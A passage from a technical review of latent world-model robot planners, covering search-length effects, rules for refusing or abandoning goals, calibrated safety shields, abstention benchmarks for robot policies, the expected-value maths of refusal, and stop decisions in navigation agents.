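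where *r* is the mean squared mismatch over the plan, σ_c and σ_r are the spreads of predicted cost and mismatch among the round's candidates, and β sets how much the mismatch counts. Dividing by the spread makes β independent of the units. An adversarial plan can still have a large advantage in predicted cost, so the method works only if its mismatch is large enough to outweigh that advantage.

| Search, without replanning | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
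|---|---|---|---|
| 300 candidates, 30 rounds | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| The same search, stopped at its best round | 56% | 68% | 80% |
| 900 candidates, 30 rounds | 45% | 59% | 76% |
| 300 candidates, 60 rounds | 28% | 64% | 75% |
| 300 candidates, 30 rounds, with the check | 76% | 79% | 81% |

The check clearly beat the best early stop on Wall and Cube, even though Tian and colleagues chose that stop knowing the test results. On TwoRoom the difference was one point. The check added at most 3.1 per cent to planning time, but it doesn't cut the number of search rounds, and long searches can still reduce success even with the check. With 60 rounds, success on Wall fell from 76 to 65 per cent. The check can also harm planners that already work. DINO-WM's success rate fell from 100 to 92 per cent on PointMaze, and JEPA-WM's fell from 67 to 52 per cent on Push-T.

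#### Mislabelled positions and replanning

Faulty data partly caused the collapse on Wall. In the recorded frames, the agent moves two units per unit of action, but the stored positions change by only one. DINO-WM learned from both and underestimates by half how far an action changes the position, so the planner chooses actions that are too large. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on positions corrected with the simulator, the adversarial rate fell from 52 to 5 per cent and success after 30 rounds rose to 82 per cent. The close agreement with Zhang and colleagues' results doesn't remove this problem if their model learned from the same data.

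The Cube results are better evidence that longer searches can do harm even without such a fault. The effect there is smaller, but three groups found it. Tian and colleagues measured a four-point drop after the best round, Zhang and colleagues got their best fixed-length result with 10 rounds, and Li and colleagues got 74 per cent with 4 rounds and 71 per cent with 30.

Replanning compensates for much of the damage on Wall. The released protocol for that task stops each search after 10 rounds, just before the plans deteriorate, and lets the agent replan. The check raised success on the first plan from 54 to 66 per cent, but after two plans success was 89 per cent with the check and 88 per cent without it. On Cube, where each search runs for 30 rounds, the check raised success with replanning from 70 to 81 per cent.

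### More candidates or more rounds

A larger search can also help a great deal. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, compared a small search (5 rounds of 64 candidates) with the released search (30 rounds of 300), using JEPA-WM and DINO-WM and 144 episodes per task. On Push-T, a single JEPA-WM plan succeeded in 12.5 per cent of episodes with the small search and 67.4 per cent with the large one.

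That comparison changes both the number of candidates and the number of rounds. A further run on Push-T partly separates their effects. With 384 candidates per round and still 5 rounds, success was 48.6 per cent. Drawing more candidates per round therefore accounts for about 36 of the 55 points. Most of the remaining 19 probably come from the extra rounds, since the large search drew slightly fewer than 384 candidates in each.

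Zhang and Li also executed every candidate from the last round. After the small search on Push-T, the candidate with the lowest predicted cost succeeded in 18.1 per cent of episodes and a random one in 1.8 per cent. After the large search, each succeeded in 66.7 per cent. The choice of candidate rarely mattered after the large search, because in 130 of the 144 episodes the final candidates either all succeeded or all failed.

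In 82 episodes of PointMaze, where a ball has to get through a U-shaped maze, some of the final candidates reached the goal and others missed it, so the choice between them mattered. The lowest-cost candidate succeeded in 72 per cent of these episodes and a random one in 74 per cent. In one search, the lowest-cost candidate had a predicted cost of 0.614 and missed the goal, while another reached it with a predicted cost of 0.627. The problem on this task seems to be the predictor, because the same latent distance ranked the candidates almost perfectly when Zhang and Li computed it from the frames actually reached. On Push-T, computing it from the frames actually reached barely helped, which suggests that the problem there is the latent distance itself.

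More candidates should help when working plans are rare among the first samples. On Push-T, the first 64 samples included a working plan in only 4 per cent of episodes, compared with 80 per cent on PointMaze. The benefit fades once the search is wide enough. Tian and colleagues started with 300 candidates per round and found no significant gain from tripling that number on any of their three tasks. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) explains the plateau by writing predicted cost as real cost plus an error. Once the errors dominate the differences between candidates, a larger search mostly lowers the predicted cost rather than the real cost. The derivation assumes a fixed set of candidates, so it is only a rough guide to a method that resamples in every round.

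Adding rounds is riskier than enlarging one batch because each round samples around the previous winners. If the errors were independent and Gaussian, the luckiest of 300 candidates would look about 2.9 standard deviations too good and the luckiest of 900 about 3.2, so tripling one batch adds little. But if an error recurs in every round, the search can keep moving towards it. *Planners Exploit Deterministic Error* (2026) demonstrates this with world models that run on low-precision arithmetic. Rounding numbers the same way every time cut success by up to 100 points. Planning worked well when the rounding was random and redrawn in each round, although the one-step errors were usually at least as large.

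Extra rounds are therefore most likely to help when the search has barely begun to narrow, as with the 5 rounds on Push-T, and when the model has no consistent error that favours bad plans. Zhang and Li tested only two budgets on most tasks, so success could have peaked at an untested budget between them.

A designer can look for such a peak by running the plan after every round on about 50 separate problems, the number Tian and colleagues suggest for their test. The round they chose from separate problems gave 56 per cent on Wall, as good as the best round in hindsight. Running the plan after every round requires returning the scene to exactly the same state up to 30 times per problem, which is easy in a simulator. With a real robot, comparing two or three round counts over repeated trials is more practical.

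## When should a planner refuse a goal or give up on it?

A search returns a plan whichever round it stops at, so the system still has to decide whether the robot should run it. The system can declare arrival, continue, give up, or ask a person for help. Refusing a goal means giving up or asking for help before the robot has moved.

The main difficulty is a lack of evidence, because the predicted residual is large whether a goal is impossible or just far away. Camera frames taken during execution provide more evidence, but they can be misleading because a good route may first lead away from the goal.

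### A rule with four outcomes

The rule below runs after each search, before the robot executes the plan. Its inputs are the predicted residual of the best plan, the observed residual, recent progress and the number of steps left. Recent progress is how much the observed residual has fallen over the last three plans, so it is unknown until the robot has run three.

```
decide(predicted, observed, progress, steps_left):
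    if observed <= tau_observed:     return "arrived"
    if steps_left == 0:              return "give up"
    if predicted <= tau_predicted:   return "continue"
    if progress is unknown:          return "continue"
    if progress >= min_progress:     return "continue"
    return "ask for help"
```

Suppose both thresholds are 0.30 and the minimum progress is 0.10 (all numbers are invented).

| Situation | Predicted | Observed | Progress | Steps left | Outcome |
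|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cube is on its mark | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 75 | arrived |
| First plan for a new goal | 0.65 | 1.10 | unknown | 150 | continue |
| The cube has been stuck against a raised edge for three plans | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 75 | ask for help |
| The cube is still getting closer when the budget runs out | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | give up |

Giving up ends the attempt and reports a failure. Asking for help keeps the goal open while the robot waits for a person, who might move an obstacle, supply a different photograph or cancel the goal. If nobody is there to answer, asking for help has the same result as giving up.

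The line about unknown progress determines whether the planner can refuse a goal before acting. As the rule is written, the planner attempts every goal for at least three plans, if the budget allows. A designer who wants the robot to refuse hopeless goals without moving could change that line to return "ask for help". The planner would then refuse every goal whose first plan leaves a predicted residual above 0.30.

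The line about the predicted residual can also fail, because a search can find plans with falsely low predicted residuals. The rule would let the robot keep running such plans until it ran out of steps. A designer could skip this line after several plans were predicted to reach the goal but didn't.

### Distant goals look like impossible ones

A planner that predicts only 25 steps ahead can find a larger residual for a reachable goal 100 steps away than for an impossible one. Suppose one plan can push a cube at most 20 centimetres. Goal A is 80 centimetres away across an open table, so the best plan leaves 60 centimetres. Goal B is 25 centimetres away, just beyond a raised edge that the cube cannot cross, and the best plan leaves 5. Any threshold that rejects goal B also rejects goal A, even though four plans in a row would reach A. Latent distance makes the two kinds of goal even harder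 to tell apart because it levels off far from the goal.

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* measures how far ahead a short plan can guide a robot arm in Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks. At points along successful expert demonstrations, the researchers compared the expert's next five control steps with 100 random alternatives. The world model predicted each sequence's outcome and scored it by how close it came to a later frame in the demonstration. The researchers defined the "plannable range" as the largest tested distance to that later frame at which, averaged over tasks, at most 10 per cent of the random sequences scored better than the expert's.

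This range was between five and ten control steps with five different encoders, while the experts needed 16 to 53 steps to complete the tasks. A predictor 81 times larger gave better forecasts but the same range. Training the predictor on five-step forecasts instead of single steps doubled the range from five to ten steps for one encoder, and training on longer forecasts did not extend it further.

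The researchers then replaced the world model with the simulator and scored candidates by the true distance of the hand and objects from the target. This ruled out forecasting and encoding errors as causes of failure. The planner still looked only five steps ahead, and its success rate fell from 92 per cent for targets five steps away to 41 per cent for targets twenty steps away. It did almost as well with the learned world model, reaching 40 per cent at twenty steps.

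The likely reason is that the robot may first have to make moves that don't yet reduce the distance to the goal, such as positioning its gripper for a grasp. Within five steps, a candidate that does this can look no better than a useless one. An expert had reached all of these targets, so a large remaining distance was not evidence that a target was impossible, even when the planner could compute that distance exactly.

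When the planner worked towards a picture of the finished task, extending its forecasts from five to thirty steps raised success from 30 to 47 per cent with the same amount of computation, and to 52 per cent with six times as much. Keeping the five-step forecasts but supplying targets from an expert run, each five steps ahead, raised success to 76 per cent, but a new goal photograph doesn't come with these targets.

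A designer who wants to use the predicted residual to decide which goals to refuse should therefore allow plans long enough to reach the goal. Even then, failing to find a plan is weak evidence that the goal is impossible. Suppose one goal in ten is impossible, and the planner finds an acceptable plan for half of the reachable goals and none of the impossible ones. Out of 100 goals, it would find no plan for 45 reachable goals and 10 impossible ones. If it refused all 55, 82 per cent of its refusals would be mistakes.

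### Estimating what the robot can reach in time

A planner could instead learn from recordings which goals are reachable within a given number of steps. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *Predictive but Not Plannable* with RC-aux, an addition to LeWorldModel. They begin with an ideal test based on *D*\*(*s*, *g*), the smallest number of steps from state *s* to goal *g*, or infinity if no sequence of actions gets there. The goal is reachable within a budget of *h* steps if *D*\*(*s*, *g*) ≤ *h*. A goal 100 steps away and an impossible goal both fail at *h* = 25, but only the impossible goal fails at *h* = 100.

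Nobody knows *D*\* for a camera-based task, so RC-aux trains a small network *R*(*z*, *z*′, *h*) to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether the robot can get from embedding *z* to embedding *z*′ within a budget of *h* steps. In training, two frames 10 steps apart in the same recording get the label 1 for a budget of 15 and 0 for a budget of 5. Without these zeros, the network could ignore the budget and learn only to recognize frames from the same recording. Pairs of frames from different recordings always get the label 0. Li and colleagues train the network on predicted embeddings as well as encoded ones.

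During the search, the network examines the predicted embeddings along each plan. For each one, it estimates whether the goal is reachable from there in the steps that the plan has left. The highest of these estimates becomes the plan's reachability score *R*, which enters the cost:

cost = ‖*ẑ* − *g*‖² × max(*m*, 1 − λ*R*)

λ is a weight between 0 and 1, and *m* is a small positive number that keeps the cost above zero. With λ = 0, the cost is the same as LeWorldModel's. For example, if two plans have squared distances of 0.65 and 0.70 and reachability scores of 0.1 and 0.9, their costs with λ = 0.85 are 0.65 × 0.915 ≈ 0.59 and 0.70 × 0.235 ≈ 0.16. The planner then chooses the second plan, although it is predicted to end slightly farther from the goal.

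Li and colleagues compared RC-aux with a LeWorldModel that had received the same amount of extra training.

| Task | LeWorldModel with extra training | RC-aux |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | 52.8% | 83.6% |
| TwoRoom | 88.8% | 98.0% |
| Reacher | 82.8% | 87.2% |
| Cube | 72.8% | 76.0% |
| Push-T | 91.2% | 90.8% |

The gain on Wall is large, but on Cube it is smaller than the spread between groups of test episodes. Much of the improvement comes from the training, which also changes the encoder and predictor, rather than from the new cost. With the original cost, the retrained model reached 74.8 per cent on Wall and 93.2 per cent on TwoRoom. With the new cost, it reached 98.0 per cent on TwoRoom.

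RC-aux never refuses a goal. If a goal is impossible and the network predicts this correctly, the reachability score *R* is close to zero for every plan. The multiplier is then close to 1, the cost is almost the plain squared distance, and the planner runs the plan that ends nearest to the goal. The score can only lower a plan's cost, so a low score can't rule a plan out.

A designer could use the same network to decide whether to refuse a goal by evaluating *R* once before the robot moves, with the current frame, the goal image and the number of steps left in the episode. Li and colleagues don't test this, and they would first have to change how they train the network. They train it only on budgets up to a chosen maximum, so unless that maximum covered the whole episode, the network again couldn't distinguish distant goals from impossible ones.

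A more serious problem is that frames from different recordings are always labeled 0, even if the robot could easily get from one to the other. A user's goal photograph never comes from the same recording as the current frame, so the network may well rate ordinary new goals as unreachable. This matters less when the planner compares plans for one goal than when it compares *R* with a fixed cutoff. Recorded routes can also be longer than necessary, as Li and colleagues point out, which makes the estimates too pessimistic. A cutoff on *R* would therefore need calibration on new goals whose reachability someone has checked, including some impossible ones.

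### Giving up when progress stops

After the robot has moved, the planner can check whether the observed residual is falling. Under a simple no-progress rule, the planner gives up if the residual has not reached a new minimum within a set number of steps. This rule doesn't depend on the predictor, but it can make the planner give up during a necessary detour.

*Aim Short to Reach Far* constructs an example in which every prediction is exact. The states lie on a curve with coordinates (*s*, *s*²), and the goal is at *s* = 2. Each action raises *s* by anything from 0 to 1/8, so every movement takes the system further along the only route to the goal. The squared distance to the goal is

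(*s* − 2)² + (*s*² − 4)²

At the starting point *s* = −1.5, the distance is 15.3. On the way to the goal at full speed, it rises to 20.6 and doesn't fall below 15.3 until the 17th action. For a planner that looks five actions ahead, every movement increases the distance and standing still leaves it unchanged, so the planner never moves.

A no-progress rule would correctly end that attempt, but reporting the goal as impossible would be wrong, because a planner that aims at a series of nearby points on the curve reaches it. A no-progress rule for that planner would have to allow at least 17 actions without a new minimum, or it would stop a run that was on course to reach the goal.

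The paper also tests frozen LeWorldModels on goals 100 to 150 actions away, using two planners with the same cross-entropy search. One aimed at the goal image. The other looked for a recorded stretch that began like the current frame and ended like the goal, then aimed at the frame five steps into it. On Push-T, aiming at the goal image succeeded in 3 of 128 trials, while aiming at the recorded frames succeeded in 89.

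All 89 successes included a detour, which the paper defines as a rise in physical error by a fixed margin above its earlier minimum. Giving up at the first such rise would have stopped all 89 trials. Of the 125 failures by the planner that aimed at the goal image, 100 had stalled, with little relevant movement near the end of the trial.

Lack of movement therefore looks like a better reason to give up than a rising distance, at least on this task, because a robot taking a detour keeps moving while a stalled one nearly stops. But a stall only shows that this planner is stuck. All 128 goals were reachable, so a planner that detects a stall should try a different target before giving up, if it has suitable recordings. The test made this easier than it would be in practice, because the method was given the number of actions between each start and its goal.

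Progress toward a goal can be even less steady in human activity. Jun, Nguyen-Truong and colleagues (2026), in *How You Move Tells What You'll Do*, used a large pretrained video network to encode sequences of everyday actions filmed from head-mounted cameras. They then counted how many sequences moved steadily closer to the last action in latent distance, using 2,000 sequences of each length. The length includes the first and last actions. The bottom row of the table is a calculation for comparison.

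| Actions in the sequence | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved steadily closer | 100% | 51% | 19% | 6% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Expected if the middle actions were in random order | 100% | 50% | 17% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

A sequence of *H* actions has *H* − 2 middle actions between the first and the last, and the chance that a random order of these runs from farthest to nearest is 1/(*H* − 2)!. The measured shares are so close to this that latent distance apparently contained very little information about how far along a person was. If the test compares only the middle actions, the 100 per cent at three actions isn't evidence of steady progress either, because a single action can't be out of order.

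These steps are whole human actions, such as whisking eggs, so the figures don't imply that a robot's latent distance becomes useless after eight motor commands. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* found that the distance to the target fell almost steadily in the Meta-World demonstrations. So how often a no-progress rule misfires depends heavily on the task and the encoder.

A designer can set the rule's patience from successful runs of the same planner by recording each run's longest stretch without a new minimum in the observed residual. With 99 runs and a tolerated error of 5 per cent, the quantile method from the section on thresholds sets the patience to the 95th shortest of these stretches. A new successful run that resembles the 99 then has at most about a 5 per cent chance of being cut off. If one successful run in ten includes a very long detour, the patience will have to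 be very long, and the planner will waste that many steps on every impossible goal.

### Calibrated shields and early stopping

Other rules estimate the chance of failure directly and calibrate a cutoff for it. In Kim and colleagues' pouring robot, a "shield" checks the movements that the robot's policy proposes. The world model simulates the next 16 proposed steps and estimates the probability of a spill at each. If the highest probability is below the cutoff, the robot executes the first 8 steps and the shield checks the next proposal. Otherwise, a prepared fallback takes over.

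The calibration used recorded spills, so its guarantee covers only dangerous movements. If new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, the shield will on average approve at most about 12 per cent of the movements that cause a spill. The guarantee doesn't limit how many harmless pours the shield blocks, and the camera-only version blocked most of them.

This shield also predicts harm, not failure to reach a goal. Gently pushing a cube against a raised edge is harmless, so the shield could allow a robot to do it indefinitely. To detect hopeless goals, the designer would have to train the classifier on attempts that didn't reach the goal.

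Another experiment by Kim and colleagues shows why giving up has to include a safe action. A robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate. Standing still would burn the wax, so a learned filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax went above 72 °C. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials with an infrared camera but failed to lift it in 17 of 20 with an ordinary camera. The ordinary-camera filter often intervened early enough, but the fallback movement it had learned left the pan on the hotplate. Kim and colleagues conclude that a filter can learn that it should intervene without learning how.

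*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) describes early stopping for vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. A second network estimates, at every step, the probability that the current run will succeed. Training pulls its last estimate towards the actual outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and each earlier estimate towards the next one. The system stops a run as soon as the estimated probability of failure exceeds a limit, which can change from step to step.

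Francis-Meretzki and colleagues calibrate the limits on successful runs. This guarantees that a new successful run stays below the limits throughout with probability 1 − α, again assuming exchangeability. With α = 0.1, the rule would stop at most about 10 in 100 successful runs. That rate covers the whole run, so more checks don't increase it.

This guarantee can hold even if the rule stops no failing runs. For example, if the second network always returned a failure probability of 0.5, the limits would also be 0.5 and no run would exceed them. How many failures the rule catches depends on how well the network separates them from successes. On tasks the network had not seen in training, the best version for each of six combinations of policy and benchmark had an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.86, where 0.5 is chance.

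The shield and the early-stopping rule control opposite errors. The shield limits how often the robot is allowed to cause harm, but it blocks an unknown amount of work. Early stopping limits how often the robot abandons a good run, but lets an unknown number of failing runs continue. With enough checked runs, both good and bad, a designer could measure both errors for either rule, although one cutoff may not keep both low.

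Neither rule shows that a goal is impossible. The success estimate of Francis-Meretzki and colleagues applies to one policy, and a low value could mean that the policy is weak. In the four-outcome rule, a low estimate is therefore a better reason to ask for help than to report that the goal can't be reached.

### How robots respond to impossible instructions

Without a refusal rule, VLA policies hardly ever decline an instruction. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks, such as opening a drawer or putting a bowl on a plate. Two versions of NVIDIA's GR00T policy received instructions that no robot arm could carry out there, including "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". A policy passed if it completed no task, touched no object and moved its arm less than 5 centimetres.

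The two versions passed in none of 400 episodes. The robot completed one of the kitchen's ten tasks, which nobody had asked for, in 61 per cent of episodes with one version and 73 per cent with the other. Both versions succeeded on more than 90 per cent of feasible instructions, so the robot was using the instruction to select a task, even though the instruction didn't determine whether it did one.

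An empty instruction had much the same effect. Six policies, including both versions of GR00T, each started moving in all 200 episodes, and five of them completed some task in 30.5 to 94 per cent of episodes.

Jang and colleagues trace this to the training data, in which every instruction comes with a demonstration of the task. Some data pipelines also delete the moments when the robot stands still. The data therefore contains no examples in which the right response is to do nothing. The training data for Du and colleagues' latent-planning controller has a similar gap, because the goal frame is always at least five commands ahead.

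One of the three remedies tested was adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction, which stopped none of the six policies. Another was a gate that compares the first movements a policy proposes for the given instruction with those it proposes for an empty one, and holds the arm still if they are nearly the same. The gate stopped five of the six policies on empty or meaningless instructions. But it only detects instructions that have no effect on the robot's movements, so it can miss an instruction that changes the movements but that the robot can't carry out.

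The third remedy was retraining. Jang and colleagues replaced 15 per cent of the training instructions with empty, vague or random text and made holding still the correct response. The retrained policies completed no task in 1,800 episodes with such inputs, although the arm often drifted more than 5 centimetres. They had learned to recognize text that doesn't look like a task, but not impossible tasks. When an instruction named an absent object, they still acted every time, and they completed some unrequested task in 66 to 70 per cent of episodes, about as often as a policy without the retraining.

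Robots can also use a vision-language model, which takes images and text and writes a plan that other software carries out. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, tested several such models on 6,069 instructions about 1,250 photographs. Every instruction called for abstention, for example because it was ambiguous, referred to a missing object, or was physically impossible, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup. A model could pass by admitting uncertainty or asking for clarification, which corresponds to "ask for help" in the four-outcome rule.

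The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39.0 per cent of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, which Google designed for planning robot tasks, abstained on 16.5 per cent. Newer models may do better. Prompting made a large difference, unlike in the tests with VLA policies. The best method raised the abstention rate to 93.6 per cent for the Gemini robotics model and 88.6 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini. A model that can answer in words can presumably act on such a prompt more easily than a policy whose only output is movement.

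The correct response to every instruction in the benchmark is to abstain, so a model that refused everything would score 100 per cent. The 93.6 per cent score therefore doesn't show whether the prompted model would still accept feasible instructions.

### The missing test with goal images

Both tests use language goals. None of the latent planning papers cited here reports a test in which the planner should refuse a goal image. Their goals usually come from recordings or expert runs, so they are reachable by construction.

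The results for language may not carry over to images. Some of the categories that Yeke and colleagues use, such as subjective requests, have no direct counterpart, because a photograph can't express "my favorite drink". Other categories do, since a goal photograph can show an object that isn't in the scene or an arrangement that the robot can't produce. It can also show the scene as it already is, in which case the planner should report "arrived" without moving the robot. A problem specific to images arises if the camera has shifted since the user took the goal photograph. No action will then make the two images match, although the robot may be able to put the cube on its mark.

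Such a test would be fairly easy to build in a simulator. For each starting position on Cube, a researcher could render one goal image 25 steps away, one 100 steps away, and one with the cube beyond the arm's reach, then measure the share of each kind that the planner attempts. A planner that refuses goals because of a large predicted residual after 25 steps should turn down many of the 100-step goals along with the impossible ones, while a planner with a useful estimate of reachability should refuse only the impossible ones.

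## What do stopping and refusing cost in usefulness?

A robot that refuses a goal avoids the risk of a failed attempt but gives up any chance of success. Whether refusing is worthwhile depends on how likely success was and how bad failure would have been. A designer who can quantify both can calculate the cutoff for refusing.

### The price of a failed attempt

Suppose a success is worth *B*, a failed attempt costs *C*, and refusing is worth zero. If *p* is the probability of success, an attempt is worth on average

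*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

which is above zero only if

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

With *B* = 1 and *C* = 3, the robot should attempt only goals it would reach more than 75 per cent of the time. With *C* = 0.05, the cutoff falls to just under 5 per cent.

This rule comes from pattern recognition. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct answers to design an optimal character reader, and *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) worked out how errors and rejections trade off in such a system. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) state that a classifier should abstain when its expected loss from answering exceeds the fixed loss from abstaining. Relative to a success, a robot loses *B* + *C* by failing and *B* by refusing, so its expected loss from attempting is (1 − *p*)(*B* + *C*), which exceeds *B* exactly when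 *p* is below *C*/(*B* + *C*).

The robot only needs to know which side of the cutoff *p* falls on, because Chow's rule depends on nothing else, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. With a cutoff of 75 per cent, the rule treats a goal with an 80 per cent chance the same as one with a 95 per cent chance. An error in the estimate matters only if it moves *p* across the cutoff. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates are wrong, and separate cutoffs for separate classes can do better. A robot that is overconfident about grasping but not about pushing might likewise need a higher cutoff for grasps.

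Refusing rarely has a value of exactly zero. If it means calling a person over, with a penalty of *H*, the cutoff becomes (*C* − *H*)/(*B* + *C*). With *B* = 1, *C* = 3 and *H* = 1, the robot should attempt anything with more than a 50 per cent chance of success. If the person then completes the task, so that refusing has a net value of 0.5, the cutoff rises to 87.5 per cent.

### A hundred goals

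Suppose a robot receives 100 goals, of which 70 are easy and 30 are hard. It would reach each easy goal with probability 0.9 and each hard one with probability 0.1. These numbers are invented, and *B* is 1. The table shows the average results of four policies.

| Policy | Successes | Failures | Net value with *C* = 3 | Net value with *C* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt everything | 66 | 34 | −36 | 64.3 |
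| Refuse the 30 hard goals | 63 | 7 | 42 | 62.65 |
| Refuse 30 goals at random | 46.2 | 23.8 | −25.2 | 45.01 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Refusing the hard goals gives up 3 successes and avoids 27 failures. Refusing is therefore better if a failure does more than a ninth as much harm as a success does good. That is probably true for a robot that drops glassware, but probably not for one that nudges a foam block around an empty table.

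When *C* = 3, the average attempt has a negative return. Refusing at random improves on attempting everything only because the robot makes fewer attempts, and refusing everything would be better still. A robot that can't tell the goals apart should therefore attempt none of them, and a score that identifies the hard goals is worth 42. When *C* = 0.05, the same score is worth nothing, because the robot should attempt the hard goals anyway.

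A designer can judge a score before deciding how to weigh refusals against failures by plotting failure rate against coverage, the share of goals that the robot attempts. The designer ranks the goals by score, lets the robot attempt only the most promising share, and records the proportion of attempts that fail. In the example, a score that ranks every easy goal above every hard one gives a failure rate of 10 per cent up to 70 per cent coverage. The rate then rises to 20 per cent at 80 per cent coverage, 28 per cent at 90 per cent and 34 per cent at full coverage. A random score gives a failure rate of 34 per cent at every level of coverage.

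*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes the equivalent plot for classifiers, with accuracy on one axis and rejection rate on the other. The plot is easier to draw for a classifier, which can produce an answer for every test image, including the ones it would have rejected. To test whether a robot was right to refuse a goal, the robot has to attempt it anyway. Failed attempts do no damage in a simulator, but they can be expensive with real glassware.

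Some designers can't measure successes and failures in the same units, for example because a success saves minutes and a failure breaks a cup. They can instead cap the failure rate and maximize coverage, or fix the coverage and minimize the failure rate. Franc and colleagues prove that both versions lead to the same kind of rule as using common units does. The system accepts cases whose expected loss is below some cutoff, refuses those above it, and if necessary chooses randomly for cases exactly at the cutoff.

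The cutoffs can still differ a great deal. With a 20 per cent cap on the failure rate, the robot in the example would attempt all 70 easy goals and 10 randomly chosen hard ones, and fail in 16 of the 80 attempts. If each failure subtracts 3 from the net value, the ten extra attempts reduce that value from 42 to 16. A cap allows attempts that aren't worth making when failures on easy goals are rare enough to keep the overall rate within the limit.

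### Wrong stops in navigation

Some navigation benchmarks directly measure how much poor stopping reduces success, because the agent must declare its own arrival. *STOPWATCH* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that search a simulated home for a named kind of object, such as a flower vase. To succeed, an agent must stop within 0.25 metres of a spot from which the object is clearly visible, using at most 500 actions.

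Their diagnosis used a vision-language model trained to imitate an expert explorer. Over 3,000 episodes with unfamiliar kinds of object, the model came within 0.25 metres of the goal in 76 per cent but succeeded in only 52 per cent. They trained a second copy that also read, before each action, a short text from the simulator's annotations that gave the objects in view and the distance to the goal. This copy succeeded in 89 per cent of episodes.

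| Outcome | Camera only | Camera and correct text |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 1,569 | 2,679 |
| Reached the goal, then stopped elsewhere | 183 | 0 |
| Reached the goal, then ran out of time | 536 | 139 |
| Stopped without ever reaching the goal | 507 | 0 |
| Ran out of time without reaching the goal | 205 | 182 |

Liu and colleagues emphasize agents that walk past the goal, which happened in 719 of the camera-only failures. False stops were almost as common, at 690, and 507 of them ended the search before the agent had reached the goal.

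Better stopping after arrival accounts for at most 24 points of the 37-point rise in success rate, because that is all the first agent would have gained by stopping correctly every time it reached the goal. The other 13 points or more came from reaching 94 per cent of goals instead of 76. The first agent would probably have found some of the extra goals if it hadn't stopped too soon, but the text may also have made the second agent a better explorer.

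The text also came from the annotations that decide success, and an audit found those annotations unreliable in about 23 per cent of episodes. An agent that reads them can get credit for stopping at a mislabelled object. On the 2,309 episodes that passed the audit, correct text still raised the success rate of the group's final system from 69.6 to 91.6 per cent, so label errors explain at most part of the benefit.

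Karim, Tabassum and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaNav*, isolated the stop decision more cleanly. Their agent, a model with two billion parameters, follows a written route through an unfamiliar building and has to stop within 3 metres of the end. They kept one trained model's navigation unchanged but replaced its stop decision with a perfect one, which stops the agent once it is within 1.5 metres of the goal. This raised the success rate from 53.6 to 72.5 per cent.

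Choosing the route was a bigger problem for the agent than stopping, though. When it was given the shortest path from wherever it stood and used its learned stop decision, it succeeded in 84.6 per cent of episodes, a gain of 31 points. That path gave it more help than the written instructions do.

### Why a better cutoff recovers so little

AlphaNav's agent stops when it estimates at least a 90 per cent chance that it is near the goal. Karim and colleagues tested lower cutoffs by replaying their recordings, and the average success rate over three trained models fell from 53.3 per cent at 0.9 to 48.5 per cent at 0.3. Even choosing the best cutoff for each building in hindsight added only 1.1 points for the model that gained 18.9 points from a perfect stop. A stricter cutoff might have helped, but the replay couldn't test cutoffs above 0.9 because each recording ends where the agent stopped.

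Places near the goal and places far from it often get the same score. Only 37 per cent of the decisions with a score between 0.8 and 0.9 were made within 3 metres of the goal. Lowering the cutoff to 0.8 would therefore let the agent stop at more wrong places than right ones.

The scores seem to separate decisions within 2 metres of the goal from the rest fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.89. The published counts imply that the agent's score exceeded 0.9 at about 18 per cent of its decisions within 3 metres of the goal and 2 per cent of those farther away. But the agent made about eight times as many decisions far from the goal as near it, so 44 per cent of its stops were false.

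Better-calibrated probabilities didn't help either. Karim and colleagues retrained the model with more emphasis on stopping, which halved the average gap between its stated probabilities and the actual frequencies. The success rate was practically unchanged at 53.2 per cent, and the share of episodes that ended more than 5 metres from the goal was 33.3 per cent instead of 32.9. Good calibration isn't enough for the cost rule for refusing either. If a robot assigns a 66 per cent chance to every goal in the earlier example, its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but it can't use them to decide which goals to refuse.

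Changing the cutoff reduces either false stops or missed stops but increases the other, while better perception can reduce both. In the final STOPWATCH system, one network describes the scene and another reads the description and acts. Liu and colleagues corrected the descriptions without retraining the network that acts. Correcting the distances raised success from 69.6 to 78.6 per cent, and also correcting the lists of visible objects raised it to 91.6 per cent.

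They also used other vision models to write the object lists, supplying the correct distances each time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna detected the goal in 89.7 per cent of the frames that showed it, compared with 77.9 per cent for their own network. But success fell from 78.6 to 72.9 per cent because Luna also listed objects that weren't there, much as a detector with a lower cutoff would.

GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model, detected 95.9 per cent of goals and raised success to 81.4 per cent, but it needed at least 9.3 seconds per step, compared with 1 second for the group's own network. Over 100 steps, that is more than 15 minutes instead of less than 2. Whether 3 more successes in 100 are worth the wait again depends on how much a failure matters compared with the delay.

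### Handing control to something else

When a robot refuses a plan, another controller may be able to take over. Refusing is then worth whatever that controller would achieve, so the plan has to beat that value instead of zero, the value of staying idle.

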